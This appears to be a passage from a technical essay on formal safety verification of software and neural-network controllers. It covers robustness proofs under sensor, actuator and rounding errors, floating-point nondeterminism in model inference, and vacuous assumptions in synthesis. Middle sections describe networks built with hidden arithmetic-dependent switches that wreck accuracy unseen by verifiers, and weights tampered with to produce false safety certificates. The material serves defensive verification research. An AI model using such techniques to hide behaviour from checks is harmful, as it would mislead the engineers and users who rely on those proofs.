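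In reality, the channel makes this choice, and a radio link may not behave as the client needs. The optimistic test is still reasonable during design because the combined interface keeps the favourable assumption. If the designer later adds a model of a channel that can reject a message twice, the next compatibility check will fail. But at the outer edge of the system there is no further component to check, so somebody has to find out whether the real network behaves as the interface requires.

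Refinement also needs a different definition when the environment must be able to help the system avoid errors. The simple definition always allows a replacement to leave out behaviour, so a supplier could deliver a transmitter that ignores all confirmations. For interface automata, a replacement must accept every input that the original accepts and may send only outputs that the original could send. Any environment that could keep the original from reaching an error can then do the same for the replacement, so suppliers can build compatible components independently.

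### Alarms about unknown code

A program checker that assumes the worst about unknown code reports a possible crash wherever a library might return something unexpected. Most of these alarms are false, and programmers soon stop reading them. AngelicVerifier, the tool presented in *Angelic Verification* (Das, Lahiri and colleagues, 2015), instead reports a possible failure only if it cannot find an acceptable assumption about the unknown code that would rule the failure out.

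The tool uses an ordinary, adversarial verifier to find a run that fails. It then works backwards along that run to find a condition that would have prevented the failure, using only the kinds of formula that the user has declared acceptable. A typical condition is that a particular library call never returns a null pointer. If the condition is acceptable, the tool adopts it as an assumption and looks for the next failure.

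A second check keeps AngelicVerifier from assuming too much. Suppose a procedure tests whether x is null and later uses x without testing it again. Assuming that x is never null would remove the alarm, but it would also make the programmer's test pointless. The tool can reject such assumptions and report the alarm.

Das and colleagues compared their tool with Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which comes with hand-built models of the code around a Windows driver. They chose 18 driver-property pairs, 13 of which contained a bug that Microsoft's tool had found, and ran their tool on them without the hand-built models.

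| Treatment of unknown code | Reports | False alarms | Known bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 33 | 25 | 5 |
| Benign | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Benign, with a simple model of how the driver starts | 13 | 0 | 0 |

(In theory a worst-case check should not miss anything. The paper does not explain the five misses in the first row.)

A simplified example in the paper shows how the benign setting can miss a bug. A driver releases a lock twice, acquires it once, and then requires the lock count to be above zero. If the count starts at zero, it ends at −1 and the requirement fails. AngelicVerifier assumes that the count started above one, so it reports no bug. When given the true starting value, it reported the bug.

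On ten further modules totalling 321,000 lines of code, AngelicVerifier matched 80% of the 68 null-pointer reports from PREfix, another Microsoft tool. It produced 104 reports, including 11 false alarms and 11 that the authors judged to be real defects PREfix had missed. The adversarial setting produced 396 reports, most of them false. Lahiri later wrote in *Differential program verification* that the tool had found more than 100 bugs in about 100,000 lines of driver and kernel code. In *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020) added the technique to that Microsoft tool.

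AngelicVerifier's assumptions about unknown code don't affect what that code does, so a wrong assumption can hide a real bug. This risk is acceptable when programmers use the tool to decide which alarms to read first, because they might also have missed the bug among hundreds of false alarms. But a safety case should not cite the absence of alarms as evidence that the driver is correct.

### A safe outcome that nobody chooses

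The same mistake is possible with a fully proved theorem. Suppose the train from the CESAR example is 210 metres from the end of its track, still moving at 20 metres per second. Its braking distance is 200 metres, so we can prove that some controller can keep it safe. An engineer who reported this theorem as "the train is safe" would be wrong, because the installed controller might accelerate for one more second. The train would then have 189.75 metres left and need about 210.1 to stop, so it would overrun the track by some 20 metres even with the brakes fully on.

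## Sensor, rounding and actuator errors as an opponent's moves

To rule out an overrun like the train's, an engineer has to prove that the installed controller never takes an action the envelope forbids. This is hard if the controller is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set by training. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method for proving this about neural networks. Its proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, which no computer chip can achieve. A later paper by Teuber and two other colleagues removes that assumption by letting an opponent choose the errors.

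### Checking a network against an envelope

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p and must keep p above 0. At least once every T seconds, its controller sets the velocity v directly. The envelope is

v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0).

The first part gives v an arbitrary value, and the test discards any value that could take the car to 0 or below before the controller runs again. KeYmaera X can prove this envelope safe with the loop invariant p > 0, a condition that holds at the start and after every cycle.

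A controller monitor is a formula that compares the variables before and after the controller runs. With a plus sign for the new values and t for the clock that times each cycle, the monitor for this car is

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position alone, choose a permitted velocity and restart the clock. A technique called ModelPlex derives such monitors from envelopes and guarantees that

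monitor → ⟨ctl⟩ (x₁ = x₁⁺ and … and xₙ = xₙ⁺),

where ctl is the envelope and the x's are the variables it sets. If the monitor is true, then some run of the envelope produces exactly the change that the controller made. A diamond is enough here because the controller has already chosen its action, and we only need to know whether the envelope permits it.

Engineers can run such a monitor during the journey, as on the train, but with VerSAILLE they use it before the car drives at all. A verifier searches for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's output violates the monitor. For the simple car, it tries to prove

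p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

for every p, where v⁺ is the network's output. If there is no violation, the network refines the envelope and the envelope's safety theorem applies to it. Every cycle that starts inside the invariant also ends inside it, so the guarantee has no time limit. The search involves no differential equations, because the proof about the envelope has already dealt with the motion.

For more realistic vehicles, the formulas contain squares and products that most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer built a tool, N³V, that approximates the curves with straight lines, passes the simpler problems to an existing verifier, and uses an exact solver to filter out false alarms.

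They tested it on adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Their larger network had 256 ReLU nodes, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. N³V found that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. After more training that often started from those inputs, the network was safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over. The proof took 124 seconds. Of four rival tools that compute how the network and the car behave together over time, only one could prove anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second on 0.009% of the same states.

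Another experiment shows that a controller can appear safe under random disturbances but not under adversarial ones. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusts drawn uniformly at random. The airship then flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. But when they checked the network against every sequence of gusts the model allows, they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences were so rare under random sampling that none occurred during the test flight.

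### Exact numbers and real chips

These proofs assume that the sensor reading, the network's arithmetic and the execution of the command are all exact. Small controllers often use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a number as an integer with an implied binary point. Cutting a number off after n binary digits past the point changes it by up to 2⁻ⁿ. With two digits, a single stored value can be off by almost 0.25. A network performs thousands of operations, and their errors can accumulate.

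Verifying the fixed-point network directly is PSPACE-hard, so no fast general method is known. The existing tools also work on bits and can't handle the real-valued formulas that describe a car's motion. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) instead keep the proof in exact arithmetic and allow for a bounded error. They treat sensor and actuator errors the same way. An earlier framework, Nexus (*Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems*, 2024), also combined a safety analysis with fixed-point code, but its guarantees cover only a limited period.

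A safety proof can treat rounding errors as an opponent's moves even though a chip has no goals. Rounding isn't random. The same calculation on the same input gives the same error every time, so a robot that keeps returning to one position will keep getting the same wrong answer. A model that treats these errors as independent and random would let them average out, which may not happen in the robot.

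### A good Demon and a bad Angel

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert start from an envelope ctl that already has a safety proof in exact arithmetic. They call it robust if the following formula of differential game logic is valid:

pre → [(angelₚᵣₑ; ctlᵈ; angelₚₒₛₜ; env)∗] post.

Here pre is the starting condition, post is the safety property and env is the physical motion. Angel adds one error before the controller acts (angelₚᵣₑ) and another afterwards (angelₚₒₛₜ). As in the earlier games, she also controls time and repetition, and the dual gives the control action to Demon. Demon wants the system to stay safe, so he is the good player and Angel is the bad one.

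Suppose the controller sets a velocity v. The error after its decision is the program

ε := ∗; ?(|ε| ≤ δ); v := v + ε.

Angel loses if she picks an error larger than δ, and Demon loses if the envelope permits no action. Without errors, robustness means only that the envelope contains a safe action in every reachable state.

To model a sensor error, angelₚᵣₑ stores the true position and then changes p by a bounded amount. After the controller acts, angelₚₒₛₜ restores the true position, because misreading a distance doesn't move the robot.

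### The robot at the wall

A robot is at distance p from a wall and chooses its velocity v, with positive values taking it towards the wall. It must keep p ≥ 0. One envelope allows only forward motion:

0 ≤ v ≤ Vₘₐₓ and Tv ≤ p.

This is safe in exact arithmetic, because the only velocity permitted at the wall is 0. But if the velocity can be off by any amount δ, however small, Angel can change the 0 to δ and the robot hits the wall.

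Stopping earlier doesn't help. Suppose the robot stops 10 metres from the wall, its velocity can be off by 1 centimetre per second, and each cycle lasts a second. Demon orders a velocity of 0 in every cycle, and Angel moves the robot 1 centimetre forward each time. After 1,000 cycles the robot is at the wall, and the next cycle takes it through. Demon can't recover the lost distance because the envelope doesn't let it order the robot to reverse.

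The second envelope allows reversing:

−Vₘₐₓ ≤ v ≤ Vₘₐₓ and Tv ≤ p.

At the wall, Demon now commands a velocity of −δ. Whatever error Angel adds, the actual velocity is between −2δ and 0, so the robot stays put or backs away. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove this envelope robust for δ up to Vₘₐₓ/2, since −2δ must not be below −Vₘₐₓ. With a second wall at distance W from the first, they also require δT ≤ W/2, because the error can shift the robot by δT in either direction over one cycle and the whole range has to fit between the walls.

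### Some permitted action, or the one the network takes

Solving the game directly would be difficult, so Teuber, Lohar and Beckert replace it with a formula about a single cycle. Let s₀ be the true state, s₁ the state as the sensor reports it, s₂ the state after the controller's choice, and s₃ the state after the second error. In slightly simplified notation, their first theorem says that the envelope is robust if

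When sensor and actuator errors are treated as an opponent's moves, the system must have a safe response to every possible error. For every state s₀ that satisfies the invariant, and every possible reading s₁ of s₀, there must be a state s₂ such that the step from s₁ to s₂ is permitted and the step from s₀ to s₃ is also permitted for every possible distortion s₃ of s₂.

For every state and every reading, there must be an action that the controller classifies as permitted and that remains permitted in the true state after the worst output error. The original safety proof then applies, because the exact envelope allows the action the system actually takes.

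Since s₂ comes after s₀, Demon may again use the true position, as in the earlier game with a faulty sensor. A robust envelope therefore does not prove that any real controller can cope with sensor errors.

The second theorem closes this gap by replacing Demon's free choice with the network's actual output:

The step from s₀ to s₃ is permitted whenever s₀ satisfies the invariant, s₁ is a possible reading of s₀, the network turns s₁ into s₂, and s₃ is a possible distortion of s₂.

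The network calculates its output from the reading alone. If the formula holds, the network carries out a winning strategy for Demon and stays safe for unlimited time under all errors within the bounds. A safety case should cite this theorem. The first theorem is mainly useful for diagnosis, because a network can't pass the second test if its envelope is not robust. An engineer who skips the first test might spend weeks retraining a network when the problem is the envelope.

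For the robot, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use a short formula in place of a network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

They set T = 1, Vₘₐₓ = 10 and W = 100. In exact arithmetic, M = 10 is safe, and the robot comes to rest at the wall. That leaves no room for error, so they lower M to 9.5 for the proof with errors, which makes the robot back away at a speed of 0.5 when it reaches the wall. They prove that the robot is safe with sensor and velocity errors of up to 0.25 each.

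In the worst case, the robot is at the wall but its sensor shows 0.25. The formula gives 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. Angel adds 0.25, so the actual velocity is about −0.006, and the robot is still backing away, but barely.

An engineer can also use a proved error bound to work out how much precision the chip can do without. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert used Daisy, a tool that generates fixed-point code and calculates a guaranteed limit on its rounding error. Their first version used 32 bits throughout and took 68 machine cycles, and its error was at most 0.00000537, far below the permitted 0.25. When they allowed errors up to 0.25, Daisy generated code that used at most 17 bits per number and took 30 cycles.

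The allowance of 0.25 has to cover every error in the velocity, including motor errors. If rounding uses all of it, the motors have to be perfect. An engineer whose motors can be off by 0.1 can give Daisy only 0.15.

### Cruise control and aircraft advisories

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert also applied the method to four real networks. Two control a car's distance from the car in front, and two come from an experimental collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The table shows how long N³V took to verify each network, first in exact arithmetic and then with errors.

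| Network | ReLU nodes | Error bound | Time, exact | Time, with errors | Machine cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration in a range | 256 | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 567 |
| Cruise control, three possible actions | 256 | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 270 | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 270 | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 656 |

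(The paper prints the aircraft bound as 25⁻³ in both its table and its text. That equals 0.000064. A slip for 25 × 10⁻³, or 0.025, is conceivable, and a safety case that relied on the figure would need to settle the matter.)

The first network was the only one whose original envelope failed the robustness test. That envelope, from the 2024 paper, requires

2B·p ≥ v²,

where p is the distance to the car in front, v is the relative speed and B is the strongest possible braking. A car that satisfies this condition can avoid a crash by braking at exactly B. Near the limit, anything weaker is too little, and the envelope allows nothing stronger.

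In the 2024 paper, the maximum braking B was 100. A car that is 50.1 units behind the one in front and closing at a speed of 100 needs 50 units to stop at full braking, so it stops in time. If an error reduces the braking to 99, it needs about 50.5 units and crashes. Any smaller error also causes a crash from some state closer to the limit. The reversing robot could protect itself by aiming slightly away from the wall, but a car already braking as hard as it can has no such option.

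Teuber, Lohar and Beckert therefore revised the envelope so that it no longer depends on exact full braking, and proved the new version safe and robust. With the new envelope, a car guaranteed only 99 units of braking has to begin braking half a unit of distance earlier in this example.

The second cruise-control network scores full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration, then picks the action with the highest score. When two scores are nearly equal, even a tiny error can change the decision, and no amount of precision eliminates such cases. The proof allows the decision to change, but shows that whenever an error within the bound changes it, the resulting action is still permitted.

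The aircraft results cover only part of the collision-avoidance system, which switches networks depending on the previous advisory. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had checked eight of these networks in exact arithmetic, for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. Only the two in the table were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the network advised reversing from a climb into a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, even the two networks in the table sometimes gave dangerous advice. Allowing for rounding errors doesn't fix these failures. If one of the two verified networks advises a climb, an unsafe network gives the next advisory.

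### What the guarantee costs

For three of the four networks, including errors increased verification time by less than half. For the first cruise-control network, verification took more than four times as long, probably because the revised specification is logically more complicated. Daisy then took between one and a half and two hours per network to generate the code. Both steps are needed only once, and the time they take seems short for a guarantee with no time limit.

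The gain in speed was much smaller than in the robot example. Choosing the precision of each number separately, instead of using the same precision throughout, saved between 2% and 6% of the bits. It made one network 0.69% faster and the other three no faster. Even with an allowance of 1.0, the first network needed 31 or 32 bits per number. The main reason to use the method is therefore its safety guarantee, and the robot example's drop from 68 to 30 cycles is a poor guide to the speed gain from a real network.

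The method also needs a bound on every error, and some bounds are easier to defend than others. Daisy calculates the rounding bound from the code, so the evidence for it is about as strong as the proof. A bound on sensor error comes from measurements or a data sheet, and it doesn't cover a sensor that has iced over. If a single reading is outside the bound, the theorem no longer applies.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, restrict the logic so that every property in it survives sufficiently small errors, instead of using numerical bounds. Roughly, the logic allows conditions such as d > 0 but not d ≥ 0, since at d = 0 the slightest error can make d ≥ 0 false. They prove that every true statement of a certain kind in this logic, about which states a system can reach, has a proof. This is useful for automated verification, but it doesn't give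 the numerical bound an engineer needs to decide between 17 and 32 bits.

### Envelopes that fail the test, and envelopes that don't exist

The first theorem gives a sufficient condition, so an envelope can fail the test and still be robust. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert explain that this can happen when the test fails only in states the system never reaches, since the test covers every state in the invariant. A tighter invariant might then make the proof work. Many published envelopes avoid this problem because their starting condition and invariant are the same, so every state in the invariant is a possible starting point.

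The test can also fail because it requires the envelope to permit the distorted action. Suppose the reversing robot may order only whole-number velocities. It could back away at −1 forever, and an error of 0.25 would never bring it near the wall, so Demon wins the game easily. But the test fails because the actual velocity could be −1.25, which the envelope doesn't permit. The remedy is to make the envelope as permissive as safety allows before testing it.

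Prebet and colleagues build some of the uncertainty into the envelope. In their highway model, the car's braking may vary between a guaranteed minimum and a physical maximum, and its reaction time may vary up to a limit. The safety proof covers all of this variation, so engineers don't need to test afterwards whether the envelope tolerates it. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert point out that many published models assume perfect sensors and actuators because the proofs are hard enough already, and their method lets engineers reuse those models.

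A verified envelope must come first, and it requires equations for the motion and a description of the safe actions. Such envelopes exist for cars, trains and aircraft, and tools like CESAR can produce more. The network also has to be small, because N³V checks every input within the invariant. The largest networks in either of Teuber's two papers have 270 nodes. Tools that check only small regions around individual inputs can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes, but they don't guarantee safety for a whole journey.

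A generous error bound can't make up for a model that describes the wrong system. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the specification and the simulator were supposed to describe the same cars but turned out to be inconsistent. Networks trained in the simulator took many actions that were unsafe according to the verified model.

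## When the deployed network differs from the verified one

A similar mismatch can arise inside the network itself. A verifier checks the network's weights and the formula that combines them, but a computer carries out that formula as a long series of additions and multiplications, and the answer can depend on their order.

### Why the order matters

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an exponent and a fixed quantity of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the computer adds the first two first, it gets 0, because 10²⁰ + 0.1 has more digits than the format can hold and the 0.1 is lost. If it adds the last two first, they cancel and it gets 0.1.

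A network adds up hundreds or thousands of terms, and the software chooses an order that keeps the processor busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a graphics processor that has to add a row of four numbers. If this row is the only work, the processor splits it between two cores and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows arrive at the same time, each core can take whole rows, and the same sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The answer to one person's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

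Hardware and software libraries also affect the order of arithmetic operations. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five PyTorch implementations of the same network layer and found that their rounding errors usually differed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists two more factors, the type of processor and the number of processors that share the model.

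The order of operations is an uncontrolled choice. Most verifiers analyze the network in exact arithmetic, or in one order of their own, and report it as safe without qualification. This treats the choice as benign, because it assumes that no other order would make a difference. Few tools make this assumption explicit.

### False proofs

Jia and Rinard showed that proofs that ignore rounding errors can be false. They used MIPVerify, a tool that checks whether any small change to an image would alter the class a network assigns to it. They darkened a test image until it only just passed verification. Then they looked within the permitted distance of that image for one almost on the boundary between two classes, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the network's answer. They found a verified image and a nearby counterexample for every implementation they tried.

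Several verifiers now take rounding into account, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that they usually account for the wrong rounding. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Szász and colleagues call it theoretically sound if its results are true of the network in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself has to round. They call it practically sound if its results are true of every output the network can produce where it runs, at the precision used there and in any order of operations that can occur there.

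Interval arithmetic, a standard way to achieve theoretical soundness, replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends of the range outwards at every step. Let ω be 2⁵³, above which double-precision numbers can represent only even integers. A verifier that calculates (1 + 1) + ω gets exactly ω + 2 without rounding, so its range contains only that number. A deployed program that calculates (ω + 1) + 1 rounds back to ω after each addition, so its answer is ω, which is outside the verifier's range.

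### Networks that react to where they run

Szász and colleagues used sums like this to build switches into a classifier of handwritten digits. They added neurons whose output depends only on how the computer does its arithmetic. When the switch is triggered, the network's accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. One switch calculates ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Three others depend on the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. From left to right this gives 512, but if ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

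The order-sensitive networks ran in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, were also run on all the networks.

| Switch | Where the network misbehaved | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
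| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a GPU, the first order-sensitive network failed on almost every image when it received them one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten. Someone who tested it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

The verifiers did best against the order switch that was triggered most often. The last row disproves any claim to cover every order, but it's weak evidence of a practical danger, since nobody saw that switch being triggered. I find the precision result more worrying than it might first seem.

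Mainstream machine-learning libraries use 32-bit numbers by default, while nine of the ten configurations used 64-bit arithmetic for checking, so the mismatch this switch exploits is common.

### Is it too hard to cover every order?

Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Interval arithmetic covers the lowest possible result of a sum if it adds the numbers in the order that produces that result, and likewise for the highest. But those orders are hard to find, and sorting the numbers isn't enough. Adding the largest number first gives the lowest total for 1, 1 and ω, but for ω and three copies of 1.25 it gives ω + 6, which is higher than the ω + 4 from adding the smallest first.

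They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would make a fast general method very unlikely, and they cite a proof that a similar problem is NP-hard. Their conjecture concerns the exact worst case. A verifier can also use a cautious upper bound that holds for every order, and numerical analysts have had bounds of this kind that are quick to compute for decades.

### Bounding the error

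Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a verifier on such an estimate. When a computer adds n products, rounding changes the total by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

plus a minute allowance for numbers close to zero. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers, and the bound holds for any order of addition. For the sum of 512 ones, ω and −ω, it allows an error of about 1,028. A verifier that used it would have to consider 0 as well as 512, and so could not overlook the switch.

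Murray's method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the winning class's score and a rival's can shrink as the input changes. In exact arithmetic, no change of size ε or less can alter the class if the gap m is greater than Lε for every rival. With rounding, the condition becomes

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original input and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance ε. As in the proofs about sensor and actuator errors, the guarantee then holds for any error within the bound.

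On a network for handwritten digits, the share of test images that Murray could certify fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although measuring the network at higher precision raised it to 32.95%. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It also doesn't yet cover the hardware-specific routines that many fast deployments use to merge several operations into one.

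### Fixing the order

Engineers can make the computer do its arithmetic in the same order each time, instead of allowing for every possible order. Most of the recent work on this concerns language models, whose answers vary even when users turn off deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

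Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server. A common explanation is that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this hardly matters for language models, because the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time. With routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

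The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when just one request in a batch of 11 needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Zhao and colleagues found a faster approach. They process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size during generation, so the fast routines always add numbers in the same order. One step of generation took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary routines, 88.4 with batch-independent ones and 32.6 with padding.

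A setting labelled "deterministic" may not remove all variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such settings in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. The tests varied the batch, how the software split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. On a small Gemma model, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues then built an engine with machine-checked proofs that these variations cannot change the result, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proofs still rely on the compiler and the hardware behaving as assumed.

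Reproducible answers need not be correct or safe. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would meet their definition. Their guarantee also covers only one fixed configuration, so a new processor or compiler may change the order of operations. But a fixed order makes a safety proof easier, because the verifier can follow that order and ignore the others. Szász and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the deployed order, precision and rounding rules.

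### Verifying the exact arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself, with every rounding step. This can reveal errors that exact arithmetic hides. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output:

x / (|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be wrong about the real program.

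Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 such problems, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and incorrect ones on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

For now, an error bound is the most practical basis for a proof about a small network. Exact verification would waste less of the safety margin, but the tools aren't ready. Fixing the order of additions works for far larger models and makes tests repeatable, but someone must still prove that the one remaining behaviour is safe. Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating-point numbers by using quantized networks, which can calculate with integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits.

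### Tampering and ordinary noise

Whether a proof should treat rounding error as adversarial depends largely on where the network came from. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers with a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic, and found no test images with false certificates at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. False certificates existed for specially constructed inputs, but only at distances of about two millionths or less.

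Murray then tampered with the networks. In the digit classifier, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates. Murray's own method certified nothing on any of the tampered networks.

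Treating rounding errors as adversarial is therefore reasonable when a network comes from an untrusted supplier, who can choose weights that make the errors large or use them to switch the network's behaviour. Training that rewards a network for passing a verifier could in principle have a similar effect without any malice, by producing weights that pass only because verification leaves out rounding. Murray's three ordinary classifiers were trained with a method designed to make networks certifiable and showed no sign of this, but three is a small sample. Optimising for speed after verification can also increase rounding errors. Winograd convolution, the fastest implementation that Jia and Rinard tested, has larger rounding errors than the others.

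Assuming the worst case is usually too cautious for a network that an engineer has trained in-house and runs on known hardware. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, and most inputs pass the check easily. But a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish such a network from a tampered one, because the tampering doesn't change the verifier's calculations. Murray's check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, so it makes sense to run it anyway and rely on arguments about ordinary noise only for the inputs it rejects.

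## Environment assumptions and what happens when they fail

An engineer who treats rounding errors as ordinary noise assumes that nobody has tampered with the network. This is an environment assumption, and the engineer claims the guarantee only under it. The bound V on walking speed in the corridor is another environment assumption.

Reactive synthesis shows clearly how such assumptions can go wrong. An engineer writes down what a system should do, and an algorithm builds a system that does it. "Reactive" means that the system keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with its environment, as a lift controller or a robot does. The specification usually has the form

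assumptions → guarantees.

The algorithm looks for a winning strategy, which makes this formula true whatever inputs arrive. Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, call a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction", since real environments usually have goals of their own. They add that the abstraction is simple, and that it is sound because a strategy that beats a hostile environment also beats one with other goals.

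The formula "if A then G", where A states the assumptions about the environment and G states what the system guarantees, is true whenever A is false. A system therefore satisfies the formula in any run where an assumption fails, however badly the system behaves.

### Assumptions that nothing can satisfy

Suppose one engineer on the corridor project assumes that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second, and a colleague adds the assumption that a porter passes every hour at 1.5 metres per second. No run satisfies both assumptions, so the formula is true of every robot, including one that drives into people. A synthesis tool could return that robot with a correct but vacuous proof, meaning one that holds only because the assumptions are never all true.

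Vacuity is often less obvious. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) discuss a requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. In an environment that never sends a request, every system meets this requirement, even one that cannot acknowledge anything. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who observed that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

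Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that vacuous elements are also common in specifications for synthesis, and built a tool that locates their causes. GR(1) is a restricted format that limits how much computation synthesis needs. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines it as giving the environment and the system each a starting condition, rules for every step, and things they must do infinitely often.

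An easy defence is to check that there is a run in which all the assumptions hold and somebody walks towards the robot. But this check would not rule out the car game in which Angel wins by braking at a standstill. Demon can pass his test as long as the car drives, and he fails it only because of what Angel does.

### A system that breaks its own assumptions

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this trick to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. Their formal example is

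(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The environment controls r, a request, and the system controls g, a grant. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". The formula ¬r W g means that there is no request until a grant comes, or no request ever again if none comes. In words:

- **Persistence** (an assumption): there is always another request still to come.
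- **Patience** (an assumption): after a request, the environment does not ask again until it has received a grant.
- **Service** (the guarantee): the system gives a grant one step after every request.

A machine whose grant output is always zero meets the specification, because every environment then violates an assumption, which makes the formula true. After the first request, the environment violates patience if it sends another and persistence if it does not. If it never sends a request, it violates persistence from the start.

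This specification did not need its assumptions, because a system that grants at every step provides the service however the environment behaves. The engineer could have deleted persistence and patience, and the stuck machine would then have violated the specification. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* presents a method for finding such assumptions and removing them while keeping the guarantees. According to the paper, unnecessary assumptions lead to controllers that are correct but fragile, because they deliver their guarantees only in very specific environments.

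Other assumptions are necessary. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that must keep visiting two opposite corners of a tiny maze and must use a central passage to do so. A second robot in the maze could make this impossible by staying in the passage forever, so the specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the other two corners.

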